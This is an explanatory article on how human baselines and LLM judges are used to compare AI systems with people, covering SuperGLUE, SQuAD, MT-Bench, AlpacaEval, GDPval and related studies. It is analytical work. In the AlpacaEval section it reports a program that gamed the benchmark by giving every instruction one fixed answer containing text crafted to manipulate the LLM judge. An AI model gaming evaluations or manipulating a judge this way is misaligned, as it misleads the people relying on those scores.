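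Wang and colleagues also selected the workers for the SuperGLUE tasks on which they measured human performance themselves. They gave workers up to 30 practice questions with the correct answers and kept only those who scored at or above the median.

Wang and colleagues also selected SuperGLUE's tasks in people's favour, which is partly why people started well ahead on it. They tested people and Google's BERT on several candidate tasks and left out those where BERT was ahead or close behind. On PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. Wang and colleagues called these human baselines "admittedly conservative" and said they depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried.

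However, systems were trained on far more examples than the workers saw. BoolQ alone has 9,427 training questions, from which a system can learn how the annotators treated borderline cases. A worker has to guess this from a few examples.

The effect of pay is harder to judge. Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour may help explain why people did so much worse than systems on ReCoRD, and that the pay rate for MultiRC, which is unknown, may explain the high human error rate there, but they tested neither suggestion. The best-paid workers also scored lower than the best system on BoolQ. On SQuAD, practised researchers scored nearly 4 points higher than a crowdworker, but they differed from crowdworkers in training and motivation as well as pay.

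### Mistakes in the answers

Wrong reference answers also lower human scores, and Declerck and colleagues found many in SuperGLUE. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes.

MultiRC labels each proposed answer to a question separately as true or false. One passage reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at the age of 81. The official labels mark "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true but "81" and "80" as false, so nobody could get all four right by reading the passage.

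Some of their other examples are less convincing. In CB, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", which is officially labeled as contradicting "they should abolish it". Declerck and colleagues object that doubting a statement does not make it false. But the instructions are to judge what the speaker believes, so the label is reasonable, and people's high scores on CB suggest they understood the task.

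The paper does not estimate how common wrong labels are. Its examples presumably come mainly from SuperGLUE's public training and development sets, since the test labels are mostly private. The examples show that the datasets contain serious mistakes, but we cannot tell how many points people lost on the test because of them.

For WiC, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen whether a word had the same meaning in two phrases. The official labels come from dictionaries and similar resources, but the people who set the human baseline had not seen the dictionaries' lists of meanings.

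| Word | Phrases | Official label | Voted "same" | Voted "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | "the line was dead" / "A dedicated line" | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | "A mother's love" / "her first love" | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | "This dough does not work easily" / "Work the phones" | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | "Fall asleep" / "She fell to pieces" | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | "a depressing picture of life" / "no clear picture of himself" | different | 18 | 7 |
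| take | "Do you take sugar" / "A reading was taken" | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority matched the official label on only three of the six items, and individual votes matched it 52% of the time, about as often as guessing. The items were probably unusually difficult, since the human score on WiC is 80%. The three on which the majority disagreed with the label are also among the paper's examples of problematic items. Still, the experiment shows that some labels depend on where a dictionary divides one meaning from another. A system can pick up hints about those divisions from WiC's 6,000 training examples.

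One way to avoid doubtful items is to keep only those on which every annotator agrees. Declerck and colleagues report that Nangia and Bowman did this for GLUE in 2019, and that human scores improved relative to systems' scores by more than 3 points on average. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because choosing items on which people agree tends to remove the ones they get wrong. A more informative result is that systems did worse on the unanimous items than on the full test set for some tasks. This suggests that they had learned quirks of the labels that helped them on the doubtful items.

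### Adding a distracting sentence

Even with a corrected human score, the questions may not measure reading comprehension. A system can often answer a SQuAD question by finding a sentence that shares words with it and copying out a name or date of the right type. Jia and Liang tested for this in 2017 by adding to the end of the paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

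In one question, systems had to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. One system answered correctly at first, but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

A program created these sentences by changing names, numbers and other important words in the question, generating a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and combining the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. Jia and Liang then either added one of these sentences at random or tried up to five and kept the one that led to the model's worst answer.

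| Average F1 | Original paragraph | One random sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, majority of three | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The last column exaggerates how easily people were distracted. If each group of workers makes a careless mistake on 3% of questions, at least one of five groups answering the same question will make a mistake 14% of the time, even if the extra sentence distracts nobody. The random sentence gives the fairer comparison. It lowered systems' scores by nearly 29 points and people's by about 3.

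This is strong evidence that those sixteen systems relied heavily on matching words. It is weaker evidence about systems that beat people, because none of the sixteen did. The best scored 81.1 on the original paragraphs, more than 11 points below the human score.

### Asking the same kind of question about other text

Miller and colleagues did test systems that had passed the published human score. They repeated SQuAD's procedure, with almost the same instructions and pay, to collect about 8,000 to 10,000 new questions on each of four kinds of text: other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on these questions without further training, and the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. As noted earlier, the systems' scores fell far more than people's on the Reddit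 posts and Amazon reviews.

| F1 | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet, 2019 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT, 2018 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF, an older system | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The Wikipedia results are evidence against the suspicion that developers competing on leaderboards gradually adapt their systems to a particular test set. XLNet lost 2.7 points on the new questions, but so did the researchers who answered them, and they had not adapted to the original test set. The new questions were probably slightly harder.

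XLNet tied with the researchers on SQuAD but scored more than 10 points below them on Amazon reviews. People lost only 3 points on the reviews, so the questions can't have become unclear enough to explain that gap. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new test sets had harder types of answer, but on Reddit this explained only 2 or 3 of the 14 points that systems lost on average.

The researchers were a demanding baseline because they had more practice and probably more interest in the result than most crowdworkers. This affects the claim that people matched XLNet on SQuAD more than it affects the drop in scores between kinds of text, because the same people answered all the questions.

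### Old failures and newer systems

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, argued that critics often understate progress by citing the failures of outdated systems.

The objection applies to both experiments if people cite them as evidence about current models. Jia and Liang tested systems from 2017 or earlier, and the newest systems Miller and colleagues tested date from around 2019. These systems were trained specifically to answer questions like SQuAD's, while today's general-purpose language models learn from a far wider range of text.

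Even within the older results, better systems were less fragile. Miller and colleagues repeated the distracting-sentence test on their own collection of systems and found that each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.5 extra points when the paragraph contained the worst distracting sentence. Each extra SQuAD point went with 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews. One system trained on several question-answering datasets did better on Reddit and Amazon than any system trained only on SQuAD, but it was still behind people, and many similar systems gained little.

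The experiments show that a system could beat the human score on SQuAD in 2019 and still read reviews much less reliably than people, but they do not show that this is true of current models.

Bowman's objection does not make the human baselines more reliable, because a score from 100 questions remains imprecise however much systems improve. Declerck and colleagues find no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, but add that without properly designed tests nobody can claim that people were still better either.

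### Current models and questions about images

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers that introduced 101 visual question answering benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers and varied how they showed people the image. In every condition, the image disappeared before people answered.

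| Image shown for | Question shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | only after the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before and after | 68.7% |
| as long as the person wanted | only after the image | 75.8% |
| as long as the person wanted | before and after | 81.0% |

Twenty models answered the same questions. Thirteen beat people who had only glimpsed the image, but only six, including two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, beat people who knew the question and took their time. The models and questions were the same in both comparisons.

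The bottom row is the most sensible of the four for comparing people with models, and Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard, but they stress that it does not show the best people can do. V*, one of the ten benchmarks, consists of questions about small details in large pictures. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in this experiment got 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They saw the pictures at most 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in.

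Among the questions that the stronger models got right and people got wrong, 76% came from V* and two other benchmarks, which supplied only 30% of all the questions. Many of the people may have been unable to see the answer. A test of whether a model understands pictures better than people should let people zoom in. For deciding whether people or a model should inspect thousands of pictures on a small screen, the lower human score may be the relevant one.

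The answer format also affected scores. Four of the benchmarks originally had more than two answer options per question. When Kang and colleagues restored those options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy fell by 18 to 26, so it would be misleading to compare a model's score in one format with a human score in the other.

### What developers should report

Many of these problems would be easier to spot if developers described how they tested people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also list any differences between the human test and the model's. If they summarise the human results differently from the model's, for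 example by taking a majority vote, they should justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another comparison, such as expert judgement.

Following the reporting standard would not improve a weak baseline, but it would let readers see what a model had beaten. A SQuAD 1.1 report would have stated that the human score came from single answers, and a SuperGLUE report would have stated next to the human BoolQ score that it came from 100 questions.

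Developers do not yet report these things consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard, which covers more than human baselines. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared in only some reports and a few appeared in none.

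## LLM judges compared with human raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly ask a language model to grade answers instead. An LLM judge can compare two pieces of travel advice or two explanations of inflation, answers that exact match and BLEU cannot usefully score. The usual justification is that a good judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

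### The MT-Bench figures

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the claim well known. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. For example, models have to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and either chose the better one or declared a tie, and GPT-4 did the same.

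LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. If its two choices differed, they recorded a tie.

Agreement here is the probability that two randomly chosen judges reach the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. It was calculated once with all verdicts and once with only the comparisons in which neither judge declared a tie.

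| Agreement between | First answer, with ties | First answer, without ties | Follow-up, with ties | Follow-up, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Two random guesses | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The paper's abstract uses the figures without ties and reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, repeats the roughly 80% figure.

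Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons, probably the hardest ones, since at least one judge saw no clear winner. The counts in the paper imply that when one judge recorded a tie, the other did so only about 30% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person agree about two thirds of the time.

GPT-4's largest lead over human raters, 85% agreement to 81%, falls just short of statistical significance, so "about the same" describes the results better than "higher". A real lead would not be surprising, because a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with individual raters more often than they agree with each other.

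Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues compared three LLM judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

| Judge | Agreement with voters, with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
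| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-3.5 and Claude contradicted themselves more often than GPT-4 when the order of the answers changed. Those contradictions counted as ties, so they are missing from the comparison without ties, where the three judges look almost interchangeable. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, an early version of Claude gave the same verdict in both orders only 24% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4.

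Agreement also depends on how far apart the compared models are in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better. CapArena's human raters showed the same pattern with image descriptions. The 85% figure comes from a set of models that includes both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy, and the figure is a poor guide to how well a judge would separate two leading models today.

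When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. They may have been persuaded because GPT-4's explanation included something they had missed, or just because it was fluent. To find out which, researchers would have to show people equally fluent arguments for the worse answer.

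### Human raters ranked among translation metrics

WMT's organisers assess a machine translation metric by how closely it reproduces professional raters' error marks. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) assessed human raters the same way. They used test sets in which several groups of people had rated the same translations, kept one set of error marks as the standard, and ranked the other human ratings alongside the metrics.

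A rater who contributed to two sets of ratings would have agreed with themselves and inflated the human score. The researchers therefore kept only passages for which they could divide the raters into separate groups. That left seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, each with 145 to 1,065 passages and translations by 9 to 15 systems.

They measured how well each set of ratings reproduced the standard's ranking of whole systems and its ranking of different translations of the same passage. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

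| Test set | Source of the ratings | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, English to German | People marking errors | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| | People giving scores | 85.9 | 47.0 |
| | BLEURT | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| 2023, Chinese to English | People marking errors | 95.2 | 52.9 |
| | People giving scores | 86.3 | 39.4 |
| | GEMBA-MQM | 93.2 | 52.8 |
| | XCOMET | 91.2 | 54.6 |
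| 2024, English to Spanish | People marking errors, then giving a score | 80.1 | 63.8 |
| | CometKiwi | 86.1 | 67.2 |

In 2020, the people who marked errors ranked highest, but in later test sets the best metrics often matched or beat people. In 2023, GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that looks for errors without a reference, was statistically tied with the professionals who marked errors at ranking Chinese-to-English translation systems. In 2024, CometKiwi, which also needs no reference, did significantly better than the human raters on both measures. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers used other human ratings as the standard.

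Proietti and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to claim human parity. They point out that the measure for single passages favours metrics over people, because metrics give finely graded scores while people use a limited number of values. People do much worse on this measure than at ranking systems.

Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. In the 2023 English-to-German set, most of the human raters were in the same statistical group as BLEU at ranking translation systems, although that set had only 145 passages.

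Their most worrying result is that a metric that assesses only fluency matched one set of human raters at ranking systems and beat them on single passages. Such a metric cannot detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. If it can match people, the translations probably differed mostly in small points of style, and the test sets were too easy to show whether people or metrics are better at finding serious mistakes.

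Because the standard is one group's ratings, a metric can also rise in the ranking by learning that group's habits. Proietti and colleagues cite a 2024 project that reached exceptionally high agreement by training a metric to imitate the particular raters. They recommend harder texts and several ratings per translation, so that a consensus can serve as the standard.

### The alternative annotator test

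A researcher with 10,000 comments to label needs to know whether a model could do the work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide that needs only 50 to 100 labelled items and at least three human annotators. For tasks with fixed labels, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, $j$. On each item, score the model by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as it did. Score annotator $j$ in the same way.
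2. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the model scored at least as high as the annotator, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which the annotator scored at least as high as the model. A tied item counts towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_j^f>\rho_j^h-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human work, so the model can be slightly worse and still win.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for having run several tests, and count the wins. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

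Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and a model label 100 comments as rude or not rude. Ann is the only one to choose her label on 14 comments, Ben on 9, Cara on 3 and the model on 9. On the other 65, all four agree or split two against two.

When Ann is left out, the model matches both Ben and Cara on the 14 comments where she is alone, and she matches both on the 9 where the model is alone. Ann and the model score the same on all the others, so $\rho^f=0.91$ and $\rho^h=0.86$. The table gives all three results with an allowance of 0.1.

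| Left out | Model ahead | Annotator ahead | $\rho^f$ | $\rho^h$ | p-value | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 14 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.001 | yes |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | yes |
| Cara | 3 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.12 | no |

Both wins hold after the correction for multiple tests, so the model passes by two to one. It was clearly less typical than Cara, level with Ben and only a little more typical than Ann. Without the allowance, it would not have beaten any of the three. Researchers using the test therefore need to choose the allowance before they see the results.

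If the model passes, the researcher can reasonably use it instead of hiring another annotator like these three, given its price. It may not be a substitute for all three together, because their majority label is usually more reliable than any one person's, and a model that misunderstands a certain kind of comment will mislabel that kind throughout the 10,000 comments.

A pass also doesn't show that the model is more often correct. The nine comments on which the model disagreed with all three people counted against it, although the people may have been wrong about some of them. If the model had made the same mistakes, those comments would have been ties and it would have done better on the test. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no correct labels are available and use the annotators' collective answers to approximate them.

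The study tested six language models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt, which is a generous way to count because each dataset gave the models many chances to pass. For free text, the scores in the first step come from a similarity metric, so the test can have all the problems of BLEU or its successors.

The original test suits datasets in which the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes only if there is enough evidence that agreement within the mixed panel is not much lower than within the all-human panel. A shortage of data therefore makes passing harder, whereas it made parity easier to claim under Microsoft's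 definition for translation. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Language models passed in about half of the paper's cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

### Steady but biased

A judge that is no better than a person on single answers can still be better at ranking systems, because developers can afford to run it on thousands of answers. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The Statistical Advantage of Automatic NLG Metrics at the System Level*, treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy and automatic metrics as biased but steady. Suppose a judge's estimate of the difference between two systems is off by $b$ on average, and a single comparison has variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ independent comparisons, the expected squared error is

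$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More comparisons shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

For example, suppose one translation system is truly 1 point better than another on a 100-point scale, and individual human ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, about the same as among Tencent's annotators. With 100 human ratings of each system, the better system gets the higher average only 67% of the time.

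An LLM judge might underrate the better system by half a point, but estimate the difference with a standard error of only 0.3 points. It would then put the better system ahead 95% of the time. Human raters would need to give each system about 1,400 ratings to do as well.

But if the judge underrates the better system by 1.5 points, perhaps because that system translates less literally, it will pick the wrong system 95% of the time. Running it on more sentences will only make the wrong answer look more certain. A bias that affects all systems equally cancels out, so only biases that favour some systems over others are harmful.

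Wei and Jia found that translation metrics predicted the better system more accurately than people did when there were few human judgments or the systems were close in quality. They assumed that people are unbiased, which isn't always true. In the translation tests, crowd workers as a group overlooked errors that professionals marked, and adding more crowd workers would not have fixed that.

A judge can produce a very accurate ranking and still be wrong about a particular kind of system. Such a bias would do the most damage in comparisons between people and machines, which matter most to claims of human parity. In THumB, the metric CIDEr ranked the four captioning systems correctly but misplaced the human captions.

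### Judges with and without a reference

An LLM judge can work with a reference written by a person, a reference written by a model, or no reference at all. With a human reference, it can avoid some of the worst faults of word-overlap metrics. A competent judge would accept "14 October 1066" as correct when the reference is "October 1066". But it would still mark a correct answer wrong if it relied on a reference that gave the year as 1067.

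Without a reference answer, an LLM judge has to recall the correct answer or work it out. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When prompted to solve the problem before grading, it still failed in 6. Failures fell to 3 when they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and included its solution in the judging prompt as a reference.

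GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. A model-written reference can help in such cases, but it is much less likely to help when the model cannot solve the problem.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on 1,200 model responses that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The judges were much better at grading answers to questions they could answer themselves. A judge could have high overall agreement with people and still do badly on the questions it could not answer.

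A judge's average accuracy can hide how poorly it grades responses to questions it can't answer itself. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a benchmark, and it correctly grades 95% of the responses to those questions but only 60% of the responses to the others. Its overall accuracy is 88%. At the same rates, its accuracy would fall to 67% on a harder benchmark where it can answer only 20% of the questions. Agreement measured on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable on hard ones, where developers most need it to be.

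Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference written by a person. With high-quality references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones. A wrong reference from a model is also risky because other models may make the same mistake. A system trained on the judge's outputs is especially likely to repeat the judge's errors, which would then be scored as correct.

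### Self-preference and style

Judges may also favour their own writing. In MT-Bench, GPT-4's answers had a win rate about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's had a win rate about 25% higher when Claude was the judge. The comparison with people matters because they also rated GPT-4's answers best, so a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right.

Zheng and colleagues did not think their data could settle whether LLM judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 and Claude favoured their own answers but also those of some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. A controlled experiment is difficult because researchers cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

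Self-preference would matter most when an LLM judge decides whether models have overtaken people, because it could tilt the result towards the models.

LLM judges can favour a style without recognising its author. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of each list before the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

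A little training can also teach a model the preferred style. The researchers trained versions of LLaMA-7B on conversations with chatbots and compared their scores on MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4, and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | MT-Bench, out of 10 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.74 | 35.2% |
| Trained on about 3,000 selected conversations | 5.95 | 37.3% |
| Trained on the full set, about 77 times as much text | 6.00 | 47.1% |

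The two trained models are nearly tied on MT-Bench but 10 points apart on MMLU. Training on the small set of conversations taught the model to write answers that GPT-4 rated highly, but it taught very little of what MMLU measures. People might well have rated those answers highly too, since the untrained model often failed to respond usefully. The MT-Bench score was a reasonable measure of how pleasant the chatbot was to use, but it reflected the chatbot's knowledge poorly.

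### Win rates against a fixed model

Some benchmarks replace the human reference with a model's answers. In AlpacaEval, a system answers 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed model. The second version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the fixed model, so a win rate of 60% means that GPT-4 Turbo chose the system's answers over its own 60% of the time. People wrote none of the answers, so the win rate doesn't compare the system with people.

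The fixed opponent makes results easy to compare, but they depend on which opponent is used. GPT-4o would have looked slightly worse than people in CapArena if people had been its only opponent, but it could have looked better if its only opponent had been a weak model.

The judge's bias toward longer answers also had a large effect on win rates. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer more briefly or at greater length, then compared these answers with its ordinary ones. Their win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on the instruction. The researchers then fitted a formula that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with human preferences for summaries. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's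 ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98.

A correlation of 0.98 shows that the ranking worked well for ordinary chatbots, but a system designed to exploit the judge can still score highly. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a program that achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving every instruction the same answer, which contained text crafted to manipulate the judge. People would have seen at once that this answer was useless. Similarly, the caption "A man is playing" had come close to a real captioning system on METEOR.

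### Judging research proposals

Judging is harder when experts disagree and nobody can check the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied such a case with *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals (unrelated to the graphic design dataset of the same name). A judge sees two proposals and must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

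The researchers' initial preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers had made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only those judgments, and only if the two scores were at least 2 points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. These filters left 92 pairs of proposals, each with one researcher's preference as the correct answer.

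*TASTE* estimated human performance using scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. For each proposal, it drew one of their scores at random, then counted the proposal with the higher score as the human choice. Excluding ties, this choice matched the label 77% of the time. That probably underestimates agreement a little, because the two scores often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. In the summary of *TASTE*, the figure is 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

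The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result is clearly below 77% but only just above chance. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored close to 60% too.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs, which is much worse than guessing.

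In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models often did so in their explanations anyway. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points on average. Models were also sensitive to the order of the proposals, and some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the proposals swapped places. This sensitivity is a fault regardless of which proposal is better.

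People agreed 77% of the time on pairs that the researchers had selected because one person strongly preferred one of the proposals, so the figure doesn't mean that experts can rank research proposals with 77% accuracy in general. They also gave their scores after a discussion with a colleague, which the models did not have.

The people also had little time to think. They had 90 minutes for the first round of 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *TASTE*, doubted that either people or models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

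More time would not necessarily have produced agreement. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Someone would have to carry out the projects to learn which expectations were right. A model that disagreed with the researchers who judged the proposals could in principle be better at predicting results, but the effects of order and wording make that an unlikely explanation for the scores here.

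Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents but scored near chance on *TASTE*. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% may be due to chance, or it could come from a consistent preference for something the researchers disliked, as with Fable 5's results on proposals that answered the same question.

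Another test of research proposals shows that a judge's standards can depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell if the research in a proposal was sound, and experts labelled some of the proposals from the text alone. With the standard prompt, the older model LLaMA-3.3-70B approved nearly everything, so it recognised every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told it to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. If most proposals in a test were sound, the lenient version would agree with the experts more often, although it would be almost useless for finding bad research.

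## Recent comparisons of models with professionals

Companies now compare models with professionals on whole pieces of work, such as a financial report, medical advice or a diagnosis. Few of these tests use word-overlap metrics, but most still depend on one person's work or on a checklist of what experts wanted to see. A claim that a model beats professionals can mean that experts preferred its work, that its answer covered more of the checklist or that it was right more often.

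### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including editors, social workers and real estate brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each one, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The published scores cover 220 of the tasks.

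To score a model, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and any attached files, then compares the professional's deliverable with the model's without being told which is which. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempts each task three times, and three experts grade each attempt.

GDPval therefore measures preference. The experts can check the facts and calculations, so their preferences reflect correctness to some extent, but they also consider style and layout. When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score and was strongest on appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its files for errors, especially in formatting, raised its win rate by 5 points. Before that, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

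The experts could sometimes guess the source. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### What a win-or-tie rate means

The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's deliverable better than the professional's or as good. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%. A year ago many readers took 50% to be the point at which a model equals a professional, but ties move that point. If two sources are equally good and a share $t$ of their comparisons end in ties, each one wins or ties

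$$\frac{1-t}{2}+t=\frac{1+t}{2}$$

of the time. With 10% ties, a model has to reach 55% to be level with the professionals, and at 50% it would still lose more often than it won.

Entering a second professional's deliverables as if a model had produced them would be a useful check. The COCO contest did this with human captions, which scored only 63.8%. GDPval has no such score, so we don't know how one of its professionals would do against another.

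This uncertainty matters less for recent models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Professionals therefore won only 15.1% of their comparisons with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 must have won more often than that unless at least 69.8% were ties, which is very unlikely.

That is strong evidence that graders preferred GPT-5.5's work on these tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than 85% of professionals, because each task has only one professional's deliverable. The scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are also too close to separate with confidence on 220 tasks.

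### How far the graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ on the same deliverable, agreement is the average of

$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on this measure, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

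Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, and chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's deliverables won 12.5% of their comparisons, and two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. This helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. The paper says that corrected measures such as Krippendorff's alpha are less applicable to ordered scores, although alpha has a version for them.

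Random disagreement among graders can't explain a win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, because it would pull the result towards an even split. A preference that most graders share, such as one for polished slides, would not cancel out.

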